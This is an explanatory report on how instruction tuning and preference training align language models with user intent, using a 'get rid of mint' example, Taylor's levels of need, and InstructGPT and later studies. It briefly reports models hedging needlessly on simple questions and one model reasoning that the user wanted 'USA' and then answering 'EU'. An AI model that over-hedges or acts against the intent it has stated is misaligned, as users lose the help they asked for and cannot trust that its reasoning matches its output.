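# Aligning language models with user intent: instruction tuning and the problem of understanding what a user wants

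## Requests, intents and two kinds of system

Aligning a language model with user intent means getting it to do what the user wants, including what the user did not write down. People leave a lot out of their requests, partly because they assume a listener who shares their situation and partly because they have not always worked out what they want. Search engine developers have faced the same problem for decades. Chatbot developers address it mainly through instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good replies, and preference training, which rewards the replies that people judge better. Both methods start from an already trained model that has no particular tendency to reply to requests.

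### How a base model treats a question

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end of the text. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, picture this process as a tree in which every partial text is a fork, every possible next token is a branch, and every finished text is a leaf.

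The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. A base model is one that has had only this training, which is also how *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) defines the term.

The training procedure does not mark questions as things to answer. On the web, a question may start a forum thread and be followed by an answer, or it may start a school quiz and be followed by another question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This is not a mistake by the standard of the model's training, since it is how a list of questions continues. Jan Leike,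 then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described a similar case with the company's GPT-3 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model was continuing a pattern as if the words came from a random web page.

A base model may also answer correctly and then fail to stop. Lambert shows how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, correctly names George W. Bush, but then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, also names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

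How common the rambling is depends on the model and the task. Cheng and colleagues tested three base models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the tuned version of each, on four kinds of task, with 100 prompts per task and 100 runs per prompt. They cut off every run at 4,000 tokens. The base models reached that limit without producing an end mark in at most 4.3 percent of runs, and the tuned models in at most 0.12 percent. So most base-model runs ended on their own, though they may not have answered the prompt.

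Before the newer training, people could get useful work out of base models, but they had to write the request as the start of a document whose most likely continuation was the answer. Adding "Answer:" after the question about France is a simple example. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes GPT-3 as a model that careful prompts could coax into performing tasks, and attributes the need for coaxing to its having been trained to predict the next word rather than to do the task the user wanted.

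### The request, the intent and the wider goal

If someone types "How do I get rid of mint?", those words are the request, also called a query when sent to a search engine. The user intent is what the person wants done, including what the request leaves out. They might want to clear mint plants from a garden bed, remove the Linux Mint operating system from a computer, or tone down the taste of mint in a sauce. Each of these possibilities is a reading of the request.

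Even after a system chooses a reading, the request is still underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the system needs to satisfy it. The gardener may or may not accept weedkiller. The computer owner may want Windows reinstalled or the disk left empty, and almost certainly has files to save first.

A user's intent serves a wider goal, and a system can get one right and the other wrong. If the gardener plans to plant lettuces in the same bed next month, a poison that lingers in the soil would fulfil the intent but spoil the goal.

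Askell and Carlsmith make a similar division in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They separate a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, and both from background standards that the user might never think to mention. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, so giving only one would take the request too literally. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want new content, so rewriting the argument would take the request too liberally. A programmer who reports one bug has a working program as the final goal and would like to hear about a second bug, though not necessarily to have it fixed. The same programmer expects the code to stay in its present programming language, which is a background standard. In the terms used here, immediate desires and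 background standards belong to the intent, and final goals are the wider goal. The document states what one developer hopes for and is not evidence of how any model behaves.

### Taylor's four levels of need

Librarians had to deal with the gap between a need and its wording long before there were chatbots. Taylor (1967), in *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries*, recorded interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists, most of them at companies and research organizations, about how they find out what an inquirer wants. Before turning to what they told him, he distinguished four levels of information need:

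1. The visceral need is real but unexpressed. It may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction, and the person probably could not put it into words.
2. The conscious need is a description in the person's own mind of an area of indecision. Spoken aloud, it would ramble.
3. The formalized need is a reasoned statement of the question in concrete terms.
4. The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to an information system, recast to suit what the system can deliver.

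The gardener might first feel that something is wrong with the herb bed, and then notice that one plant is crowding out the rest. A formal statement of the need could be "What will kill mint roots and spare the thyme beside them?" But the system receives "How do I get rid of mint?", which doesn't mention the thyme.

Taylor called the last level compromised because inquirers phrase it with the system's files in mind, sometimes even naming a particular book or report. One request for a directory address developed into a search on molds. Another inquirer asked for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week*, but the real subject was a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. A third asked whether a certain place existed but needed information on rat repellents. In Taylor's account, a skilled librarian works back from the fourth level to the third, and if possible to the second, before searching.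 Asking about the purpose is often most useful, since people who cannot define what they want can usually explain why they need it.

The evidence for this is thin by present standards. Taylor spoke to a small number of specialists whose clients were motivated and critical, and noted that no quantitative data existed. He had offered the four levels beforehand as a general description, and as convenient points on a continuum, rather than deriving them from the interviews. They are best taken as a vocabulary, but they still reveal a difficulty in the idea of user intent. The request corresponds to the fourth level, while the intent fits best at the third. A user who is still at the first or second level may not yet have a definite intent for a system to discover.

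Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024), in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, apply the four levels to current technology. They say that older search systems typically support only the third and fourth levels, while systems built on language models could help at all four, for instance through an exploratory dialogue with someone who feels only a vague unease. They call their list of such aids speculative. They also point out that users now have to learn how to write effective prompts, which suggests that the compromise at the fourth level remains in a different form.

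### What goes in and what comes out

Older search is matching-based retrieval. A query goes in; the system scores existing documents against it, and a ranked list of those documents comes out. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *From Matching to Generation*, give two standard ways of computing the score. The first works on shared words. For a query q and a document d, the relevance is

Relevance(q, d) = Σ weight(t, d) × weight(t, q), summed over every term t that occurs in both.

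The weight of a term rises with the number of times it appears in the text and falls with the number of documents in the collection that contain it. In the mint query, "how" and "do" therefore have almost no weight, while "mint" has a lot. This helps only a little, because pages about the herb and pages about the operating system both contain the word "mint".

In the second method, a neural network turns the query and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A page about digging up spearmint can then score well without containing the phrase "get rid of". In both methods, the system chooses among existing texts, and the user decides which results to open.

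A generative system takes a request, often with the conversation that preceded it, and writes its own answer. It may look up documents first and draw on them, or rely on what the model learned in training. Li and colleagues also describe retrieval systems in which a language model generates the identifiers of documents. These count as search systems here because the user still receives a ranked list of existing texts. A results page can show the herb next to the operating system, but, as Aliannejadi and colleagues observe, a generative system usually gives a single answer.

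### Inferring an intent and carrying it out

Suppose that among people who type "How do I get rid of mint?" with no further context, the probability is 0.6 that they mean the garden plant, 0.3 that they mean Linux Mint and 0.1 that they mean a mint taste in food. The numbers are invented. They make it possible to work through a formula from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, which splits the production of a reply into two parts:

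P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over all intents I.

Here R is a reply, and C is the context, which is everything the model is given, including the latest request. The factor P(I | C), which Liu and colleagues label "Inference", is the probability the model assigns to an intent given the context. The factor P(R | I), which they label "Execution", is the probability that the model would produce the reply given that intent. Multiplying the two factors for each possible intent and adding the products gives the probability of the reply.

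Let R be any correct set of instructions for removing Linux Mint. A model would not write such instructions if it interpreted the request as coming from a gardener or a cook, so two of the three products are zero. Suppose one model knows the procedure perfectly and its probabilities match the invented ones. Its chance of helping the computer owner is 1 × 0.3, or 0.3. A weaker model gets the procedure right only half the time, but it has seen an earlier message about a laptop and so gives the Linux reading a probability of 0.9. Its chance is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The weaker model is more likely to help this user, and more knowledge of operating systems would not raise the first model's chance above 0.3.

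Real models can be lopsided in this way. Liu and colleagues found that the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7 to 48.5 when a task's instructions arrived piece by piece over a conversation instead of all at once. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had earlier noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that making models like GPT-3 bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent. OpenAI thought the further training mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2 percent of the computation and data used in pretraining.

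The formula assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that once the intent is fixed, the rest of the context makes no difference to the reply. This is only roughly true, because the wording of a request also affects the reply's tone, length and even language. Counting all of these as part of the intent would preserve the assumption, but then there would be too many intents to list, and it would be harder to tell whether a poor reply came from inferring the intent wrongly or acting on it badly. Taylor's user at the second level poses another problem, because no single I is yet that user's true intent.

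A low value of P(I | C) for the right intent can have two causes, which need different remedies. The model's probabilities may not match what people mean; if it gave Linux Mint a probability of 0.01, better training could correct that. Or the context may not contain the answer. In the mint example, the uncertainty is about 1.3 bits, slightly more than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question could remove. Liu and colleagues argue that a larger model cannot recover information the user never supplied, and will default to what the average user would mean, which here is the plant. Their argument is convincing for the second cause but does not apply to the first.

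The formula also assumes that the model treats the text as a request. A base model might follow the mint question with "How do I get rid of bamboo?" That continuation fits the most likely reading, that the question is about a garden, but it doesn't help the gardener.

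## How instruction tuning teaches a model to treat text as a request

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining and changes only the training text, which now consists of requests paired with good replies. After training on enough of these pairs, the model predicts a reply as the most likely continuation of a request, so it answers the question about mint instead of following it with a question about bamboo.

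### Turning a pair into a training example

Developers put each pair into a chat template, a fixed layout that shows which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) uses a simple one: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the reply. When someone uses the finished model, chat software puts their text into the same layout, adds the assistant's marker and lets the model continue from there. Typing "Answer:" after a question had a similar effect on GPT-3, but in the tuning data only a reply ever follows the assistant's marker.

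During training, the model goes through the reference reply token by token. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, given the request and the reply so far. The loss is a number that measures how badly these predictions went. For one pair, in the form that Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) give in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, it is

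Instruction tuning minimizes the loss L = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token j | request, tokens 1 to j − 1 of the reply), where the sum runs over the n tokens of the reply.

Suppose the request is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference reply is "Paris." This reply has three tokens: the word, the full stop and a marker that ends the turn. Suppose also that the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 (invented numbers). The natural logarithms are −1.61, −0.69 and −2.30, and the loss is the negative of their average, about 1.5. Half of it comes from the end marker, because the base model gives most of the probability to tokens that continue the text. The training software then calculates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the loss, and adjusts each number slightly to lower it. After many such steps on many pairs, the probabilities might be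 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, for a loss of about 0.14. The probability of the whole reply, the product of the three, has risen from 0.01 to 0.65.

That product is P(R | C), which the earlier formula split into inferring an intent and carrying it out. The loss contains only the product, with no separate term for intent, and it does not reward a different reply that would have served the user equally well, such as "It's Paris." Anything the model learns about what people want comes from the interpretation that a person or program chose when writing the reference reply.

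### Leaving the request out of the loss

The sum in the formula includes the reply's tokens but not the request's, which developers call masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: the model's job is to write the assistant's part, not the user's, and a loss on request tokens wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorize requests. In the example about France, the request has seven tokens and the reply has three. Without masking, if every token counted equally, most of the loss would measure how well the model writes questions.

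Several groups have nonetheless included the request in the loss. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on seven datasets, both with the loss on replies alone and with requests included. GPT-4 judged the models' replies against those of an older OpenAI model. On a dataset of long requests with short replies, including the requests raised the share of wins from 4.4 to 9.8 percent. On LIMA, a set of about 1,000 pairs, it made almost no difference (33.1 against 32.9 percent). Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting (memorizing the training replies). The LIMA model that also learned to predict requests did slightly worse on its own training replies but better on replies from a different dataset. On this explanation, predicting requests helps because it gives the model something else to learn when the replies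 offer little, not because it teaches the model to understand users.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when the training replies were short, a small weight on request tokens (0.01 to 0.5) gave the best results on multiple-choice questions and short answers, while a weight near 1 was better for long answers.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, training 525 models. They combined five base models with three datasets and tried 35 ways of weighting request and reply tokens in each of the 15 settings. The usual loss never had the best average score over five benchmarks, and equal weights did in one setting. The best weighting beat the usual loss by 6.55 percent on average.

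The case against the usual loss is weaker than these figures suggest. If all 35 weightings were equally good and differed only by luck, the usual loss would still fail to come first in any of 15 settings about 65 percent of the time. The 6.55 percent figure also compares one fixed choice with the best of 35, picked on the same benchmarks that supplied the scores. But luck is a poor explanation for the six settings where the gain exceeded 10 percent, so the usual loss probably does hurt performance in some cases. Nobody has a dependable rule for predicting which ones. Shi and colleagues found the most benefit where requests were long compared with replies, while Chatterjee and colleagues found the opposite tendency, though their comparison rests on only three datasets.

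Chatterjee and colleagues also reworded requests, misspelled them or changed their format without changing their meaning, and measured how much this affected each model. A spelling mistake should barely affect a model that attends to the user's intent. But the usual loss produced the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 settings. Llama-3-8B tuned in the usual way was more sensitive to these changes than its base model, whichever dataset it was tuned on.

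Masking is still the convention, but some current recipes don't follow it. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. During instruction tuning, the developers hid tokens in both requests and replies, exactly as in pretraining. They made 12 passes through about 25 billion tokens of request-reply pairs. In other recipes, instruction tuning is the first of several stages. Lambert lists preference training next, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, and the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 3.1 32B in that order.

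### Who writes the pairs

The procedure is the same wherever the pairs come from, but the pairs decide what the model takes a request to be.

| Training data | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the replies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN and T0, as OpenAI used them | Researchers, who added instructions to existing datasets | The creators of those datasets | About 1 million examples each |
| InstructGPT demonstrations | OpenAI's customers and labelers | Labelers | About 13,000 requests |
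| Alpaca | A language model | A language model | 52,000 pairs |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | 50,000 examples in the version Shi and colleagues used |
| LIMA | Mostly users of websites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit | Mostly users of the same websites | About 1,000 pairs |

FLAN and T0 are collections of academic tasks rewritten as instructions. For example, a researcher takes film reviews already labeled "positive" or "negative" and puts the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" in front of each one. The label becomes the reply. Such a pair contains no intent to infer, because the instruction was written to fit an existing answer. INTERS, a later collection, does the same for search tasks.

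InstructGPT is the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3. Most of its training requests came from people trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. Few usable requests existed at first because people seldom gave plain GPT-3 an instruction, so labelers wrote their own. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included worked examples, and others matched uses that people had described when applying for access. OpenAI later took at most 200 requests from any one user and removed personal details. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

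Alpaca avoids the cost of labelers by using Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes new requests modeled on a few human examples, then writes the replies. The new model can therefore pick up the older model's habits in interpreting unclear requests. ShareGPT has real requests, but its replies also come from a model. Its advantage over single pairs of request and reply is that a user who was misunderstood may have said so in the next message.

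### The labeler's guess

Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to do their best to infer what the user wanted from each request, and to consider unstated wishes, such as that the reply be true. Labelers were told to skip a task if it was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers had only the text to go on and might have inferred something the user never meant.

Skipping very unclear requests seems sensible if the aim is a clean set of good replies, but it also limits what the model can learn. This is an inference from the procedure, not a measured result. A good assistant would respond to such requests by asking what the person means or offering two or three possibilities. If labelers skip them, the demonstrations contain few examples of that behavior. They also don't show when a request is too unclear to answer, because almost every request the model sees at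 this stage is one that somebody considered answerable and answered.

Requests that are only somewhat unclear cause a different problem. In the mint example, the garden plant had an invented probability of 0.6. Ten careful labelers who see only the request will all write about the plant, because it is the best guess. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the training replies, so these ten replies push the probability of that reading toward 1, not 0.6, and the model learns to treat the request as unambiguous.

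The argument that instruction tuning teaches a model to always commit to one reading of a request has limits. Labelers could write a clarifying question as their demonstration, and the model has already seen many people ask one another what they mean in its pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, which a model that always committed to one reading would be unlikely to do. The gap is in teaching the model when to express doubt, and later stages of training may fill or widen it.

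### Why a million academic examples did worse than 13,000 demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, separately on two academic datasets, FLAN and T0, and compared the results with the same model tuned on labelers' demonstrations. The test requests came from customers whose data had not been used in training. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's reply to the demonstration model's only 29.8 percent of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8 percent of the time. The FLAN and T0 models still did better than plain GPT-3, and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt.

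Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that academic datasets favor tasks that software can grade, such as classification and question answering, while customers mostly wanted something else. In a labeled sample of customer requests, classification made up 3.5 percent and question answering 15 percent, while open-ended generation, such as writing a story, made up 45.6 percent and brainstorming 11.2 percent. The second is that even a very large academic collection covers a narrow range of the things people would think to ask.

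The comparison gave the demonstrations some advantages. The test requests came from the same source as the ones the labelers had answered, and the judges were mostly the people who had written the demonstrations or colleagues hired in the same way. The mix of uses also reflects OpenAI's early customers, not the more than a billion people who use chatbots now. But FLAN and T0 each supplied around 75 times as many examples, so these advantages are unlikely to explain the whole result. The model learned from those examples to treat text as a request for a short, checkable answer, which most customers were not asking for.

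### Does tuning teach understanding or bring it out?

InstructGPT could follow some instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about computer code, although its tuning data contained very little of either. This fits OpenAI's view that the training mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had.

LIMA gives the best-known version of the idea, which it calls the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that a small amount of tuning is enough to produce good replies in the desired style. In Shi and colleagues' tests, untuned Llama-2-7B won 0.01 percent of comparisons with the older OpenAI model, and the same model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 pairs won 33 percent. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own version of the model after much more tuning, including preference training, won 79 percent. A small dataset is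 enough to get a model to reply, and to reply well fairly often, but more training can improve it further. iLLaDA likewise kept improving as its instruction tuning was repeated.

#### Training on replies alone

An and colleagues devised a harder test called Response Tuning. They deleted the requests from the training data, along with the marker that opens the user's turn, so each example was only the assistant's marker followed by a reply. A model trained this way learns what replies look like, but it cannot learn from this data which reply belongs to which request. When they tested the model, they included the request and checked whether the reply fit it.

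It usually did. An and colleagues used four base models and three sources of replies: Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly, a set of 15,000 pairs written by people. Three undergraduates rated the models' replies to 805 test requests. For Llama-3.1-8B the raters accepted these shares of replies:

| Source of replies | Trained on replies alone | Trained on full pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 97% | 99% |
| Dolly | 87% | 96% |
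| LIMA | 87% | 93% |

They accepted 5 percent of the untuned model's replies. That figure measures how rarely the base model answers in this format, not what it can understand, since base models produced relevant text when the prompt was simply laid out as "Query" and "Answer".

Refusals gave a similar result. An and colleagues mixed a few hundred refusals into the replies, each explaining why the assistant would not help, and again left out the requests. The models then refused dangerous requests about as often as models trained on the full pairs. They had to recognize which requests the refusals applied to, even though this training never paired the two.

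One weakness of the design is that replies often reveal the missing request. An and colleagues' example begins "I'd love to help you plan your 3-day Paris itinerary!", which restates the request before answering it. Deleting the request therefore leaves some of its connection to the reply intact. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the replies with 1,000 news excerpts, and the model still gave suitable answers to a range of requests. This partly answers the objection, although GPT-4o had first rewritten the excerpts and adjusted their tone.

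Chatterjee and colleagues did the reverse, training models on requests and giving the replies no weight. With a large and varied dataset, this still improved on the base model in four of the five benchmarks, including one that checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions. With smaller datasets, the improvement was mostly limited to that benchmark. They also found that ordinary tuning hardly changed the probability of the correct reply in most of the models they examined. If training on either requests or replies alone helps, models must learn the link between the two largely in pretraining.

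#### What the "brings out" view leaves unexplained

The models trained on replies alone were weaker on details. An and colleagues tested models on 500 requests that break down into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 69 percent of the requirements after training on replies and 77 percent after training on pairs, while Gemma-2-9B met 74 and 79 percent. One request asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with a semicolon between them. The model trained on replies produced the right kind of content, but it put the keywords first and separated them with commas. Much of user intent lies in such details, so the gap of 5 to 8 points matters more than the high acceptance rates suggest.

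A second difficulty is that tuning changes how a model uses the text in front of it, as well as its style. *Context-Parametric Inversion* reports that when the context contradicts what a model learned in pretraining, the model's reliance on the context first rises during instruction tuning and then falls. The pattern appeared with several general-purpose datasets. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that most base models go along with a contradictory belief in the context at least as often as their tuned versions do. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was an exception, with the tuned version agreeing with the stated belief 18.1 percent more than the base model did.

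Tuned models can still follow what a user supplies, but they accept bare assertions less readily than base models do. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports experiments that placed a false fact in the context of models from three families. When the fact appeared as a terse substitution, tuned models rejected it much more often than base models. When a coherent passage with evidence supported it, the difference nearly disappeared, and both accepted it in 88 to 100 percent of cases. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning* also found that tuned models got worse at using information from the user when the request was in the chat template, and linked this to a bias about the roles of user and assistant. Both findings fit a milder version of the "brings out" view, in which tuning leaves the model's abilities in place and changes when it uses them.

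*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) suggests that tuning changes more than a model's style. Models sorted words into living and nonliving things, and some words appeared twice. When the experimenters replaced a model's earlier answers with dots, repeating a word still helped base models a little but hindered tuned models, as if the missing answer counted as evidence against the earlier judgment. Released tuned models have usually been through preference training too, so instruction tuning may not account for all of the change.

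#### Instructions against patterns

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests what tuned models do when an instruction conflicts with a pattern in the conversation. In one conversation, the user asks the assistant to answer every question with "USA". The experimenters then add 1 to 50 turns in which the assistant answers "EU" instead. Finally, the user asks one more question and the model answers freely. Camassa and Shiller ran 13 models on 16 instructions. Some instructions called for a fixed phrase like this one, and others for a real task, such as translating each question into Russian after a series of translations into French.

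With fixed phrases, the models followed the instruction 27 percent of the time on average, ranging from 99 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 1 percent for Qwen3 235B, a much larger model. After three contrary turns, only six of the 13 models still followed the instruction more than half the time. On real tasks, the average rose to 43 percent. Compliance also depended on what the instruction said. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87 percent of the time when the required phrase was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, and 6 percent when it was false or expressed the opposite.

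These failures can occur even when a model correctly infers what the user wants. In one case Hermes-4 70B, which reasons in writing before it answers, wrote that the user wanted "USA" and that it would say so, then answered "EU". Camassa and Shiller tested three of the models on two other instructions. One required reading each question but answering in one word, and the other let the model ignore the question but write a few sentences. The one-word answers were as fragile as the fixed phrases, while the longer ones held up at least as well as the real tasks. So the risk comes from short, repetitive output, which a model can copy without attending to anything else.

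In another case, the same model was arguably right to give way. After 43 translations into French, it reasoned that the user might have asked for Russian by mistake. A real person who had received 43 French translations without complaining might well be content with French. The scoring counts this as a failure, so the experiment measures obedience to the first message, which is close to user intent but not the same.

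OLMo 3.1 32B offers the most useful comparison for the "brings out" view because its developers released versions from different stages of training, all built on the same base model. After instruction tuning alone, the model followed the instruction in 4 percent of trials, both with fixed phrases and with real tasks. After a single contrary turn, it already failed to follow the instruction more often than not. Some of this tendency begins in pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested base models of the OLMo 3 family on examples whose answers formed a pattern that the final question broke. On a letter-counting task, the 7-billion-parameter model copied the pattern almost every time throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model did the task more often, but could suddenly go back to copying.

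Adding preference training, which trains a model on which replies people prefer, raised the average rate at which OLMo 3.1 followed a request over a competing pattern to 11 percent with fixed phrases and 22 percent with real tasks. After only one contrary turn, the rate rose from 43 to 85 percent with fixed phrases and from 30 to 94 percent with real tasks. The final stage of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement. These results cover one model in an artificial setting, and every version followed the pattern instead of the request when the pattern was longer. Still, instruction tuning had taught this model to answer requests but not to keep following them against a competing pattern, and most of the improvement came from preference training.

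## How preference training rewards a guess about intent

Instruction tuning can only raise the probability of a reply that somebody has already written. In preference training, the model writes its own replies, people compare them, and the developers train the model to produce more replies like the ones people chose. "It's Paris." can now be rated as highly as "Paris." But the people comparing replies still have to decide what the user meant, and the model learns to follow their interpretation. Ouyang and colleagues used preference training to make InstructGPT. After tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations, they trained it in two further steps.

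### From rankings to a score

For each request, a labeler ranked between 4 and 9 replies from best to worst. The model tuned on demonstrations wrote most of these replies. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 replies give 6 comparisons and 9 give 36. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 requests and dropped the pairs that labelers ranked as equal.

It used the remaining pairs to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of token probabilities. Given a request x and a reply y, it produces a score r(x, y). For each request, training minimizes

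Loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, other reply)), summed over the pairs.

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Applied to the gap between two replies' scores, it gives the chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring reply: 50 percent for a gap of 0, 73 percent for a gap of 1 and 88 percent for a gap of 2. The loss is low when the reward model gives a high probability to the choices labelers made. It depends only on the gaps, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

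### Training against the score

In the second step, the model receives a customer's request and writes a reply, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI repeated this 256,000 times, using about 31,000 different requests. The quantity to maximize, averaged over requests and the model's own replies, is

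r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, and π₀(y | x) is the reply's probability before this step. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so the penalty for a reply that has become ten times as likely is 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05. Without a penalty, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, because labelers never compared anything like it.

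The training objective for the main version of InstructGPT has one more term, γ × log π(text), averaged over passages of pretraining text, with γ = 27.8. It rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because preference training alone had lowered the model's scores on several academic benchmarks.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3 percent of the time, and 71 ± 4 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat a model of the same size tuned only on demonstrations 73.4 percent of the time, which is a better measure of what preference training added. A separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data,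 favored InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate. The improvement is large, but in every comparison the labelers were judging responses to requests written by strangers.

### The labeler is not the user

The labelers who ranked replies, like those who wrote demonstrations, saw only the text of the request, not where it came from or what the user planned to do with the reply. Under their instructions for the final evaluations, they still had to credit a reply for answering the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it wrongly.

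Labelers agreed on 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected if they chose at random. The figure doesn't separate disagreement about what the user meant from disagreement about which reply was better written. Higher agreement wouldn't prove much about intent either, since labelers can all misread the user in the same way.

To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so the data rarely shows where a second labeler would have disagreed. Labelers marked 7.9 percent of the reward model's training requests as ambiguous. The share with more than one plausible reading is probably higher, because labelers mark a request as ambiguous only if they notice a second reading.

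OpenAI also tested whether the reward model had only learned the habits of particular labelers. It trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labelers and tested them on the choices of the rest. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by the labelers they were trained on and 69.6 percent of choices by the others. The small difference suggests that reward models learn something labelers have in common, but this experiment could not test whether users share it.

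### A question ends the episode

Each training episode consists of one request, one reply and one score. Suppose the model replies to the mint question by asking, "Do you mean the plant, Linux Mint or the flavor?" The episode ends there, so the reward model scores only the question, not the instructions the model could have written after an answer.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, an answer to the wrong reading is worth 0, and a correct answer after one question is worth 0.9 because of the delay. If 60 percent of users mean the plant, answering about the plant at once is worth 0.6 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9. InstructGPT's episodes ended before the second reply. An episode that included that reply could reward the model for asking, and some later training does this.

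A labeler could still think ahead and rank a clarifying question highly. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations counted asking for clarification as helpful only where an instruction was "too confusing". A labeler who thinks of just one reading of the mint request won't find it confusing. Instructions to labelers can influence a model in this respect. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's habit of hedging on simple questions came partly from telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

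### How the majority reading wins

Suppose labelers interpret the mint request as users do, with 60 percent thinking of the plant, 30 percent of Linux Mint and 10 percent of food. Suppose also that each labeler ranks an answer that fits their own interpretation first, a clarifying question second, and an answer that doesn't fit last. Then 60 percent will choose instructions for removing the plant over a clarifying question. A reward model that fits these choices scores the instructions ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the question, even though 40 percent of users meant something else.

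The gap doesn't show why labelers were split. Labelers might also split 60 to 40 between two sound answers about the plant because one is slightly clearer, and the gap would be the same. Always giving the clearer answer would then be harmless, whereas always giving the favored answer in the mint case fails four users in ten.

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the preference. Without the term for pretraining text, the objective is maximized when the probability of each reply is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.02, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the plant answer against the question by more than 600 million. Training stops far short of this solution but moves toward it, so the model can end up almost always giving the kind of reply that only a modest majority of labelers preferred.

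The result depends on which replies the labelers see together. Suppose a ranking also includes an answer about Linux and one about food, and labelers prefer the clarifying question to the Linux answer 70 percent of the time and to the food answer 90 percent of the time. Because the reward model must fit all the pairs with one score per reply, the best-fitting gap between the plant answer and the question shrinks to about 0.17. That gap would still multiply the odds of the plant answer over the question several thousand times at the limit. Such mixed rankings were probably uncommon, since most replies came from a model that had already learned the labelers' favorite readings from their demonstrations.

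The example also assumes that labelers judge from a single reading. If just over 10 in every 100 noticed the ambiguity and switched from the plant answer to the question, the question would win. Preference training can therefore teach a model to ask clarifying questions, but only if enough labelers see the need for them.

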